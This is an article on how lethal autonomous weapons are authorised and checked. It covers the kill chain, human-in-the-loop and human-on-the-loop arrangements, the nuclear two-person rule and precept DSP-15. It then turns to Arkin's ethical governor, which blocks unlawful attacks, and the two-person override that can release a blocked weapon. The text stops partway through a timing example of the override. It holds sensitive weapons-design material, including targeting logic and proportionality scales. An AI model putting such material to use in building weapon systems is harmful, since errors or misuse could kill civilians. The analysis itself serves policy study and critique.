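# Two-key authorisation and ethical overrides for lethal autonomous systems

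## Background: how a lethal action is authorised and where it can be blocked

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had a few such weapons since around 1980, and governments have discussed limits on them at the United Nations since 2014. Much of the argument is about authorisation, meaning who must agree to an attack and who can stop it. Under two-key authorisation, an action needs separate, valid commands from two authorised people. Where software checks attacks against the laws of war, an ethical override is a human command that releases a weapon the software has blocked or holds back one it has cleared.

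### From detection to attack

Military staff call the steps that end in an attack the detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how the US military has automated one part of this sequence after another since the 1940s, from finding and tracking a target to steering the munition in its last seconds. Safety engineers have written rules about where checks belong, and the most detailed American set is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). The stages are listed below, with the checks a designer can place at each.

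| Stage | What happens | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A commander sets the search area, the time limit and the classes of target | The commander approves the mission or withholds approval |
| Detection and tracking | Sensors pick up an object and follow its movement | An operator removes the object from the possible targets |
| Identification | Software compares the object with a library of approved targets | Software blocks the attack if nothing matches; an operator rejects a doubtful match |
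| Selection | A person or the software picks the object to attack | An operator approves the target; a superior denies permission |
| Arming and firing | The weapon receives a command to arm and then a command to fire | An operator sends or withholds each command; software blocks a shot that breaks its rules |
| Flight | The munition steers itself to the target | An operator aborts the attack, if a data link still reaches the weapon |

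The Department of Defense calls such a check a "deterministic checkpoint", a point at which an operator or software can review the weapon's planned behaviour and allow or block it. Reviewing software should be simple and predictable enough for engineers to verify, even when the program it reviews is neither. One example is the ethical governor, a software component that blocks any lethal action that would break the laws of war and rules of engagement encoded in it.

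A check early in the sequence can catch fewer mistakes than one near the end. The Department of Defense advises that weapons should fire only with the consent of a human, or of controlling software under criteria that an operator has set or verified beforehand. Its examples of consent include both the launch itself and a separate permission to fire some time after launch. An operator who consents by launching has agreed to a kind of target in a certain area, and may never see the object that the weapon hits. In another of the Department's examples, a later check catches a mistake when a controller asks for permission to fire on friendly forces and the superior who receives the request recognises them and refuses.

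### Three arrangements of human involvement

Military writers call a system "human in the loop" if it waits for a person to approve each attack. SAGE, the air defence network that the United States brought into use in the late 1950s, worked this way at first. It turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range, and the operators ordered the attack. A weapon that always waits for such an order falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

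A person can still approve an attack with little time to think or no way to check the information. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, point out that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide on a shot, and that beyond visual range the pilot relies entirely on what sensors and computers report. Approving an attack also does not always mean approving each target. The CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, flies to a group of vehicles that a person has chosen and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons classes the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group.

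Under the "human on the loop" arrangement, a person supervises the weapon and can stop it. The Patriot air defence system and the Aegis system on warships both have automatic modes for raids too large for operators to handle target by target. In those modes, the system engages targets unless a supervisor stops it, an arrangement called command by negation. Operators can also quickly return either system to human control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the area.

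Finally, some weapons need no human action after launch. The US Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water. Once activated, it used its own sonar to detect hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it found one. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine's logic excluded surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The LOCAAS, a small flying munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, also needed no human action after launch. Defence officials decided against fielding it because they judged the risk of mistaken attacks too high, particularly as the search grew wider or longer, and a data link would have added cost and a new vulnerability. The danger of a weapon therefore depends largely on what else might be in the area it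 searches, and not only on whether a person is involved.

### The laws of war and the rules of engagement

A person or program that checks an attack needs a standard to check it against. The laws of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, apply to autonomous weapons as they do to all other weapons. Three of these rules matter most here.

- Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects.
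- Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm it can be expected to do to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions in attack oblige an attacker to take feasible steps to keep civilian casualties down, for example by checking the target again or waiting for a street to empty.

Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force in a given operation. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. A commander might, for instance, forbid all firing beyond a certain river, even if there are lawful targets on the far bank. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by the roboticists Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, builds this difference into its weapon design. The laws of war supply absolute prohibitions, while the rules of engagement also supply instructions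 to attack. The weapon may attack only if it has such an instruction and no prohibition applies.

Software can apply some of these rules far more easily than others. A boundary on a map is simple to encode, but proportionality requires weighing lives against military advantage. Horowitz and Scharre report the argument that people should make that judgement even if a machine could make it lawfully, because it is moral as well as legal.

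### What happens when nobody acts

An approval is a positive act without which the weapon cannot fire, while a veto is a power to stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. The two give much the same control while an operator is alert and has time. They differ when the operator does nothing, perhaps because another target has taken up the operator's full attention or the enemy has jammed the radio link. A designer choosing between them is choosing which mistakes to risk in such cases. A weapon that needs approval will not fire, which may mean missing a target or leaving a ship undefended. If the operator has only a veto, the attack proceeds and may destroy an airliner or kill a friendly patrol.

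The Department of Defense advises that a weapon should go into a safe state if it unexpectedly loses communication for a set time. With that feature, a jammed link has the effect of a veto. The feature does not help when the operator has a working link but fails to notice that the system has picked the wrong target.

Approvals can also become outdated. An earlier edition of the same guidance, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), describes a drone that loses its link just after its weapons have powered up and an operator has sent the command to fire. The drone turns for home and regains the link on the way, and it is then unclear whether it will carry out the old command. The Department says that the drone and its weapons should default to a state the operators expect, and that designers must consider limiting how long an undelivered message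 stays valid.

### From the two-person rule to precept DSP-15

Splitting control between two people is a practice older than nuclear missiles. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history from Sandia National Laboratories, describes its earlier use in protecting money and gold. By 1855 an English railway company was carrying bullion to the coast in safes with two different locks. It tried to keep the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train, but thieves copied both. Safe-deposit companies also used pairs of keys, and in 1904 a committee of American bankers complained that attendants often handled both.

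Fred Iklé, who studied the danger of unauthorised detonation at the RAND think tank, later recalled that a single airman might at times have had access to an American nuclear weapon. In the same recollection, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, he says he recommended coded locks and two people in charge of critical controls. There is firmer evidence for October 1961. Records published by the National Security Archive (2022) show that Sandia, which did much of the safety engineering on American warheads, recommended a "two-man rule" that month, under which no single person would have access to a weapon. Sandia's engineers feared equipment failure and accident, but also deliberate misuse, at a time when the United States was placing more weapons overseas and on high alert.

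The rule took several physical forms. On bombers, a new cockpit switch required a second crew member to affirm the intent to release a nuclear bomb. In missile silos, as Wellerstein (2018) explains in *Two-man rule*, engineers set the two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. Some coded locks used split knowledge, with one person setting half of the code and a colleague setting the other half.

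The US Air Force's stated purpose for its two-person rule, quoted by Wellerstein, is to prevent anyone working alone from making a mistake with a nuclear weapon or doing anything to it without authority. Because the rule is meant to catch honest errors as well as sabotage, the second person must do more than turn a key. According to Pedersen, Air Force instructions going back to at least 1993 require both people to know the task and to be able to detect a wrong or unlawful act quickly.

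The 2007 guide applied a similar idea to unmanned weapons. Its Design Safety Precept 15 (DSP-15) requires "a minimum of two independent and unique validated messages in the proper sequence" before a weapon can fire. One message arms the weapon and the other fires it. Each must result from a separate action by an authorised entity, and the two should not both originate on the launching platform. The command to arm must not count as permission to fire, even if the weapon has already selected a target.

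DSP-15 is weaker than the nuclear rule in that it requires two messages but not two people, so a single operator may send both. The Department of Defense defines an authorised entity as an operator or a "control element", which could include a machine. One of its examples is a naval system that finds, evaluates and engages air targets without further human input once somebody enables its automatic mode.

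DSP-15 also has a different purpose. The Department links the precept to its safety standards for fuzes and rocket ignition, and explains that no single failure should be able to arm and fire a weapon. This protects against an electrical fault or a slip of the hand, but an operator can comply fully and still be wrong about the target.

The guide was advice to programme managers, and the Department listed no existing policy that imposed DSP-15. The 2021 edition keeps the two messages as a consideration under another precept, DSP-4, and uses the number 15 for a rule about common controls and displays. By then Arkin and colleagues had adapted the 2007 wording for ethical overrides so that the two messages must come from different people.

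### Four views on who should decide

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about which of these checks to require. Some want a machine that can refuse an unlawful attack. Some would let people overrule that refusal in an extreme emergency. Others hold that a person must approve every lethal action, while others think it is enough for a person to supervise the system and be able to stop it. Part of the disagreement is moral, mainly about whether the threat of catastrophe can justify breaking the laws of war. The rest is about how often human approvers catch a machine's mistakes, what a second approver adds, and how much a defence can be delayed and still work.

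## A machine that can refuse to fire: the ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has done the most to develop the view that a machine should be able to refuse an unlawful attack. In 2006 he proposed a project on the subject to the US Army Research Office and received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The project produced an opinion survey, as well as a design and prototype of the ethical governor.

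In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin accepts that no machine will behave perfectly in war. But he thinks a machine could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result.

### Why Arkin would not rely on soldiers alone

Arkin's main evidence is a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Just under 10% said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents. Just over half of the soldiers (55%) and 40% of the marines said they would turn in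 a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Mistreatment was about twice as common among troops with high levels of anger. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even with training, to obey the laws of war under the strain of battle.

*Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?*, a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, points out that, by the same figures, about 90% of the troops reported no such mistreatment. Both readings are accurate, but Arkin's claim depends on how often troops kill unlawfully, which the survey does not measure. It covers opinions, kicks and broken property. There is no matching figure for robots either. A robot that attacked the wrong people in one engagement out of fifty could easily do more harm than an army in which one soldier in ten has kicked someone.

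Arkin also gives reasons to expect robots to behave better than soldiers, the most important being that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure approaching in the dark may shoot because waiting could be fatal, whereas a commander can let a robot wait, move closer or take the first bullet. Arkin and colleagues infer that a robot's self-defence could never excuse killing civilians. They concede that armies may not build robots this way, but hold that an ethical system must work like this. They would also let a robot defend soldiers under attack, which brings back the pressure to shoot quickly.

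Designers can also leave out anger, fear and the wish for revenge. Arkin adds "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. He says this probably played a part when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources before firing. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence might deter some.

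Soldiers must obey only lawful orders, and Arkin and colleagues extend that rule to machines. They write that a lethal robot has a right, and even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. In their design, the robot refuses by blocking the command, which means that the variable giving permission to fire stays false and the weapon stays disabled. The machine needs no conscience or understanding to do this.

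The project's own survey, summarised for the Army in Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), found some support for the idea. Of the respondents, 59% would give an autonomous robot the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. But 56% opposed letting an autonomous robot take human life, whether in open warfare or covert operations. Many respondents evidently wanted a robot to be able to refuse orders but did not want armies to use it. The typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots and technology, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

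### The parts of the governor

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as a "bolt-on component" between a robot's ordinary control software and its weapons. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. When the control software proposes a lethal action, the governor checks the proposal before it can reach the weapon.

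The design has a short formal statement. Let P be the set of all the responses a robot could make, and let the Greek letter ρ (rho) stand for any one of them. P<sub>l-unethical</sub> is the set of lethal responses that would break the rules. For every response the robot carries out, the following must hold:

ρ ∉ P<sub>l-unethical</sub>

The symbol ∉ means "is not a member of", so the line means that nothing the robot does may be an unethical use of lethal force. The designers write lethal response j in situation i as ρ<sub>lethal-ij</sub>. If the response is in the set of ethical lethal responses, the governor allows it. Otherwise, the governor replaces it with the null response ø, in which the robot does not fire, or with another response that the rules allow. It also notifies the robot's planning software, so that the robot can try something else, and reports to the operator which rule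 the attack would have broken.

The designers express the rules as constraints, each written c<sub>k</sub> and belonging to a set C. Forbidding constraints encode the prohibitions, and obligating constraints encode the commander's instructions to attack. Each constraint is a small record, and the table shows the one relevant to the cemetery example below.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
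| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions are for human readers, while the software uses the logical form, which here is true if the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. "Active" means that the constraint applies to the current mission. Another field sorts constraints into classes so that the software can check them in order.

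### From a proposed attack to a decision

The governor runs only while a commander has authorised lethal force, the attack serves a military need and a person has accepted responsibility for the mission. The last of these conditions is the business of the responsibility advisor, another part of the same design. Each time the control software proposes an attack, the governor goes through these steps:

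1. It turns sensor data, mission orders and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone", the area where the commander allows attacks.
2. It checks whether the identification of the target is certain enough. If not, the robot does not fire, but it may manoeuvre to get a better view.
3. It tests every active forbidding constraint. If even one is true, the attack is off.
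4. It tests the active obligating constraints. At least one must be true.
5. It looks for a weapon and a way of using it that keep the expected civilian harm proportionate to the importance of the target.

The whole rule can be condensed into one line:

Fire only if D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ R

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". D stands for a sufficiently certain identification, each F for a forbidding constraint, each O for an obligating one, and R for a proportionate way to attack. Arkin and colleagues require an obligation, not just legality, because an obligation ties each use of force to an instruction that a person gave.

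Under the rule, a robot holds fire when it should have attacked if a programmer forgets an obligation, but if the programmer forgets a prohibition, the later steps may not stop an unlawful attack. Missing evidence can have the same effect as a missing prohibition. If a mosque appears on no map and the sensors do not recognise it, the system produces no statement about a cultural landmark, so the prohibition protecting the mosque never applies. The governor is cautious when a target's identity is uncertain, but not necessarily when information about the target's surroundings is missing.

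If a prohibition blocks an attack because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Arkin and colleagues studied this problem with a real case in mind. In video footage from an American Apache helicopter, the crew fires on three insurgents planting a bomb and kills two. The pilot is then told to kill the wounded survivor.

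### Comparing weapons and expected harm

The last step, proportionality, differs from the others because it compares amounts of harm. The designers base it on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that attackers must avoid aiming at civilians and also try to reduce the harm they foresee but do not intend. The software therefore searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians.

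The prototype starts with the most effective weapon. It checks each position from which that weapon would destroy the target, rejects any that would violate a prohibition, and selects the one with the lowest expected harm. If that harm is still too great for a target of that importance, the software repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon meets these conditions, the robot does not fire. The designers made up the following values for a demonstration involving an attack on a small convoy.

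| Weapon | Effectiveness against the convoy | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

A second set of made-up values determines how much harm is acceptable. People grade a target's military importance from 1 to 5. The software allows no collateral damage at grade 1, a low level at grade 2, a medium level at grades 3 and 4, and a high level at grade 5.

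So the software only applies a legal judgement that people have already made. Whoever wrote the scale decided how many civilian deaths a tank is worth, and whoever grades the tank decides which line of the scale applies. At grade 5 the scale sets no upper limit on civilian deaths, so only the separate prohibitions could stop the attack. A real system would need a more careful scale, but somebody would still have to decide in advance how to weigh lives against military advantage in situations nobody had yet seen.

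### The fighters in the cemetery

In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. Arkin's team rebuilt the event in MissionLab, their software for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone flies a set route with authority to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks if they are inside a kill zone. It finds the fighters in a cemetery inside one. Its control software, which the team had set to attack every enemy it identified, proposes to fire.

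| Statement | True or false | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The drone has identified the target as enemy fighters | True | The checks continue |
| The target is outside the kill zone | False | This prohibition does not apply |
| The attack would hit a hospital | False | This prohibition does not apply |
| The target is close to a cultural landmark | True | This prohibition applies and blocks the attack |
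| The target is an enemy gathering inside the kill zone | True | An obligation to attack exists but cannot lift the block |

The governor tests prohibitions before obligations. If any prohibition applies, the governor sends a signal that keeps the weapon from firing and reports the reason to the commander. The obligation to attack still holds, but in this design no obligation, however pressing, can outweigh a prohibition.

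The example shows that the logic works, but also that encoding can change a rule. The constraint's full description forbids attacks on cultural property, while its logical form also forbids attacks on anything nearby. The designers also had to decide that a cemetery counts as a landmark. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property lets armies depart from its protections in cases of imperative military necessity, but the constraint has no such exception. Here the encoding favours restraint, but a programmer could just as easily narrow a rule.

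The real commanders had also held their fire, so the simulation offers no evidence that a machine would do better.

### What the simulations tested

In another simulation, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. An obligation to engage enemy convoys applied, and no prohibition ruled out the attack as a whole. The software rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital, because a prohibition covered hospitals, and those that would have damaged the apartment building, because the convoy was not important enough to justify the harm. It chose a position from which a GBU-12 bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. An ethical governor can therefore permit an attack that it predicts might kill civilians, as the laws of war sometimes do.

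Both runs took for granted almost everything that would be difficult in a real attack. The drone's data already identified the people in the cemetery as fighters and the vehicles as a military convoy, and included the hospital's location and each bomb's damage radius. Nobody was trying to deceive the drone. The team described the work as a proof of concept, and the tests showed that software could apply the encoded rules in the intended order, but they could not test Arkin's larger claim. That would require comparing a robot's mistakes with those of soldiers facing the same situations.

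The team also built a component for attacks that turn out worse than the governor predicted. This "ethical adaptor" keeps a number called guilt. The designers stress that the word implies no feeling in the robot. After each strike, the adaptor compares the damage the robot observes with the damage it expected. If the difference is larger than a set threshold, the number goes up by

Guilt<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>j</sub>(β<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>)

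where β<sub>j</sub> measures the harm in situation j, including friendly and noncombatant casualties, θ<sub>i</sub> is a threshold set for robot i before the mission, and a<sub>j</sub> is a weight between 0 and 1. As the total rises, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. The robot can then still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed what happened, unless operators override the restriction.

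In one simulation, a robotic helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no serious damage to buildings. Ground forces reported two dead noncombatants, and the robot observed a badly damaged building nearby. The adaptor raised the guilt value in response. A robot should become more cautious after learning that it misjudged a strike, but this adjustment happens only after people have died. The weight a<sub>j</sub> is also questionable because the designers make it smaller for more important missions. The same two deaths would restrict a robot less if its mission mattered more to the commander.

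### Whether a machine can recognise a lawful target

If a robot's software mistakes a farmer carrying a shovel for a fighter carrying a rifle, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still allow the attack. Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty, but they acknowledged in 2012 that this was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also objects that nothing in the design ensures that the robot and its governor classify a situation correctly. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, Arkin's best-known opponent on this subject, has long argued that robots lack the sensing and awareness of context needed to tell fighters from civilians.

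Arkin replies that people also make such mistakes, and that a robot will one day make fewer. It can carry sensors that people lack and draw on reports from other robots, soldiers and aircraft. If doubt remains, it can hold its fire, because it need not put its own survival first.

That last reply is persuasive for a ground robot with time to approach a suspicious figure. It helps less with a missile in its final seconds of flight, or when soldiers nearby are under fire and need protection. It also works only if the robot's measure of certainty is accurate, because a system that reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time will pass the governor's threshold and keep making mistakes.

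Machine vision has improved greatly since 2012, which strengthens Arkin's forecast for identifying objects, but not necessarily for judging a person's legal status. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a shepherd guarding his animals or a soldier trying to surrender. A clear image may not show which he is, since that can depend on what he did an hour ago or is about to do. The outside intelligence that the governor uses may help, but it can also be wrong.

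### Whether programmers can encode the law

Even with perfect sensors, someone has to turn legal rules into statements that software can test. Arkin himself set out the difficulties in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office. Ethical rules are usually abstract, and their terms change meaning with context. They may not specify an exact action even when they clearly apply. They also conflict, often with no agreed way to resolve it.

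Sharkey's example is the word "civilian". The 1949 Geneva Conventions leave much to common sense, and their 1977 protocol defines a civilian essentially as anyone who is not a combatant. Neither provides a test that a computer could run. William Fleischman, a computer scientist who has examined the governor as software engineering, also doubts that programmers can capture this kind of legal judgement.

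Arkin answers that a military robot needs only a small part of morality, and that much of this part is already written down. In an interview with Robohub, a robotics news site, he said that much of his team's work could be based on first-order predicate logic, a basic formal language for statements about objects and their properties, because the rules are often so explicit. He responds similarly to the complaint that a robot has no compassion. The laws of war already protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded, so a robot that obeyed them would, in his view, show compassion in its conduct. Opponents who object even to lawful killing by machines do not accept this, and a later section covers their argument.

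Arkin's answer works better for some rules than for others. A ban on bombing a listed hospital is explicit enough to encode, although the case is less clear if someone is firing from the roof. The governor also has a clear rule for conflicts between an obligation and a prohibition, since the prohibition always takes precedence. For proportionality, however, the prototype depended on an invented scale. In 2010 Arkin included translating international law into a form that machines can use in a list of "daunting problems", along with recognising combatants.

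### Whether the governor blocks too much

Nyagudi Musandu Nyagudi, who has proposed a different way of controlling autonomous weapons, complains by contrast that the governor blocks useful functions. The design gives some grounds for this, since a robot cannot fire if its identification falls slightly below the threshold, if one prohibition applies, if no obligation applies, or if it finds no proportionate way to attack. The designers also treat the null response as ethically safe. That is usually true for a drone hunting for targets, but a robot guarding a field hospital might let the patients die by holding its fire.

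Arkin replies partly by stating his priorities: he hopes to reduce civilian deaths without eroding military performance, and a blocked robot can look for another way to carry out its mission. If the governor still blocks the attack, Arkin and colleagues consider letting two people overrule it, but suggest that it may be wiser to omit this option. They say a weapon without it could err only by failing to fire. That is true of errors people could cause by overruling the governor, but a wrong identification or a missing rule could still lead the weapon to make an unlawful attack.

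Nyagudi and Sharkey could both be right about the same machine. A governor with crude rules might stop a robot from firing in cases any soldier would find easy, and let it fire on people a soldier would recognise as civilians. Making the governor stricter would reduce unlawful attacks but increase wrongful refusals, and only better recognition and better rules could reduce both.

### Later designs and use in the field

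Researchers have since adapted the idea for other uses, some far from war. Arkin's chapter for UNODA describes a governor for a small humanoid robot that steps in when relations between a person with early Parkinson's disease and a caregiver start to go wrong. Its rules come from manuals for occupational therapists. Deontic logic, which has its own symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition, is an option for those who find first-order logic too weak. Welsh used it in 2017 to extend the governor to new areas. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* goes further, with layers of increasingly expressive logic above a robot's ordinary software.

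In Arkin's account, the military project closest to the ethical governor comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Researchers there worked on unmanned undersea vehicles that check a mission plan against ethical constraints beforehand and monitor for violations during the mission. In a test reported in 2016, a vehicle had to search an area without entering forbidden regions. Such boundaries are among the easiest rules to encode, and the vehicle did not have to tell fighters from civilians.

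British researchers studied how to know that such software will do what its designers intended, a question Arkin's simulations left open. Dennis and colleagues used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. They applied it to software that picks the most ethical plan available to an unmanned civil aircraft, for instance when fuel is low or another aircraft strays into its path. In Bristol, Vanderelst and Winfield built a layer that predicts the consequences of a robot's possible actions and can suggest a better one, and tested it on two small humanoid robots. A formal proof can rule out some programming errors, but it cannot show that the specification states the law correctly or that the sensors have identified the right person.

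In 2017 Arkin judged that such ethical software was probably "a decade or two away" from the battlefield. Communications of the ACM had earlier reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use his system. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, still lists conformity with just-war practice, the problem Arkin set out to solve, among the main issues in the field.

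No fielded weapon is publicly known to contain an ethical governor. Some weapons have had much simpler blocks, such as the logic that kept the CAPTOR mine from attacking surface ships. That logic only had to tell submarines from surface ships, and almost all submarines are military. A governor for use on land would have to establish whether a person was a combatant and weigh civilian deaths against military advantage.

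## Two people who can overrule the machine

A commander may think an attack is important enough to go ahead even though the governor has blocked it. A 2009 report by Arkin and colleagues considers this case and describes how people might overrule the governor. An override to fire lets the weapon fire despite the block, and an override to stop disables a weapon that the governor has cleared to fire. Both go through the responsibility advisor, the part of the design that shows operators what they are authorising and records their acceptance.

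In the design by Arkin and colleagues, only people can lift a prohibition on the robot. The social scientist Perri 6 had assumed in 2001 that armed machines would set their own rules aside in certain emergencies. Arkin and colleagues did not trust a machine with that decision, because it would be unclear who was responsible for the result.

### How two people release a blocked weapon

Arkin and colleagues started from DSP-15, the safety precept that requires separate messages to arm and to fire a weapon. They kept most of its wording but changed its purpose. About 80 technical experts from government, industry and universities had helped develop the 2007 precepts, according to Demmick's *Safety of Unmanned Systems*.

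| | DSP-15 (2007) | Override to fire (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the two messages | To arm the weapon and then fire it | To lift the governor's block |
| Senders | One authorised entity may send both | Two different authorised entities |
| Origin | At least one message comes from outside the launching platform | Both messages come from outside the launching platform |
| Order | Fixed | Fixed |

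The rule about origin matters if the robot has a fault or an enemy has taken control of it. DSP-15 allows something on board to supply one of the messages, so a single person outside could complete the pair. Under the 2009 rule, nothing on the robot can stand in for either person. The designers suggest that the two should be the operator and the operator's immediate superior, each with a coded authorisation. Put together, their instructions amount to roughly this procedure:

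1. The governor refuses an attack, and the advisor shows the operator each prohibition that the attack would break.
2. A short text explains each violation. The operator can also read any expert opinions on similar cases, and the relevant laws of war.
3. The operator confirms that he or she understands each violation and checks it off. The operator may lift one prohibition or several.
4. Two authorised people send their messages in the required order, and the advisor checks that both are valid.
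5. The weapon can now fire. The system logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities and legal counsel.
6. If the shot would still break a rule, the system warns the operator again, and the operator must confirm before firing. The designers call this a "two-trigger" pull.

Once the override takes effect, the robot no longer counts as autonomous. It becomes what the designers call an extension of the soldier, a robot under a human's direct authority, especially over lethal force. The operators must accept all responsibility for what they do with it.

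The notice goes out only after the advisor has accepted the override, so lawyers can review the decision but cannot prevent it. In Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, Arkin says he hopes the notice will discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. It may well deter someone acting in anger, but would be less likely to deter an officer who expects superiors to approve. The 2009 report also proposes sending the notice to "International Authorities" but doesn't name any. A government at war would probably resist reporting its own possible crimes to outsiders.

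The check-off procedure fits some refusals better than others. Arkin and colleagues describe showing the operator a list of violated prohibitions and a warning that no obligation exists. They do not describe what the operator would see if the governor refused because the target's identity was too uncertain or because it found no proportionate way to attack. Yet overruling the governor to fire at a target it cannot recognise is at least as dangerous as breaking a known rule.

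The procedure also treats a factual correction like a decision to break the law. If the governor's map still shows a mosque that burned down years ago, an operator who knows this must check off a violation, find a second person and trigger a legal notice, just like an operator who intends to bomb a mosque full of people. If such map errors were common, most overrides would be harmless, and operators and lawyers might stop reading the warnings carefully. A separate way to correct facts, with its own checks, would reserve the override for cases in which people mean to set a rule aside.

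A two-key override is hard to reconcile with later official guidance. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide advises that a weapon should carry out only valid commands and that "a system cannot violate predefined rule sets". An override to fire would therefore be invalid unless the designers had written the exception into the rules. The Department also wants each weapon to take commands from one authorised entity at a time, so that two controllers cannot give it conflicting instructions. Designers of a two-key override would have to treat the two key-holders as a single entity.

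### Stopping an attack takes one person

An operator can stop an attack alone, directly from the console. Arkin compares this control to "a big red button" marked "don't shoot". It needs no second message, and the operator doesn't have to read an explanation first. According to the 2009 report, the advisor should tell the operator which obligations the stop neglects, but this cannot delay the stop.

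The difference exists because wrongly releasing a weapon may kill people, while wrongly stopping one usually leaves another chance to attack. Waiting for a second person to approve a stop would also take time, during which the weapon might fire. And an operator may have a good reason to stop that is hard to explain in two seconds, such as a feeling that the people on the screen are moving like a family.

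A mistaken stop can still be serious, for example if the robot is protecting a patrol under fire. Someone may also press the button by accident. The 2021 guide gives the example of an abort switch that needs two separate actions in a set order, both of which one person can perform. The Department of Defense adds that the controls must be efficient enough for the operator to finish in time to prevent an accident. Arkin's single button is faster but easier to press by mistake.

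The Department of Defense specified in a 2007 guide that an emergency stop must not create new hazards. Cutting all power to a ground robot may be safe, but doing the same to a drone would make it fall. The override to stop avoids this by disabling only the weapon, though it cannot call back a bomb that the drone has already dropped. An ordinary cease-fire order to air defence units has a similar limit, according to the same guide, because it lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets.

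### A command that reverses the governor

The design stores the governor's decision in a true-or-false variable, permission to fire. Arkin and colleagues use a four-row table to show how an override changes this variable.

| Governor's value | Operator's override | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | The governor has refused, and the weapon cannot fire |
| False | True | True | The operator releases the weapon against the governor's decision |
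| True | False | True | The governor has cleared the attack, and the weapon can fire |
| True | True | False | The operator stops an attack that the governor has cleared |

The rule behind the table is the exclusive OR, which gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With G for the governor's value, O for the override and P for the final permission to fire, it reads:

P = G ⊕ O

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive OR, so the override, O, has no fixed meaning. It reverses whatever the governor has decided, releasing a weapon that was blocked or stopping one that was cleared.

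This is dangerous if the governor changes its decision while a command is on its way. Arkin and colleagues explain in their 2012 overview that the governor recomputes its evidence and rechecks the rules in every cycle in which the control software proposes an action. The following example, with invented times, shows what could happen to an operator who wants to stop an attack on a truck.

| Time | Event | G | O | P |
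|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 seconds | The governor clears the attack | True | False | True |
| 0.4 seconds | The operator sees children beside the truck and presses the override | True | False | True |
| 0.9 seconds | The governor receives new sensor data, recognises the children and refuses | False | False | False |
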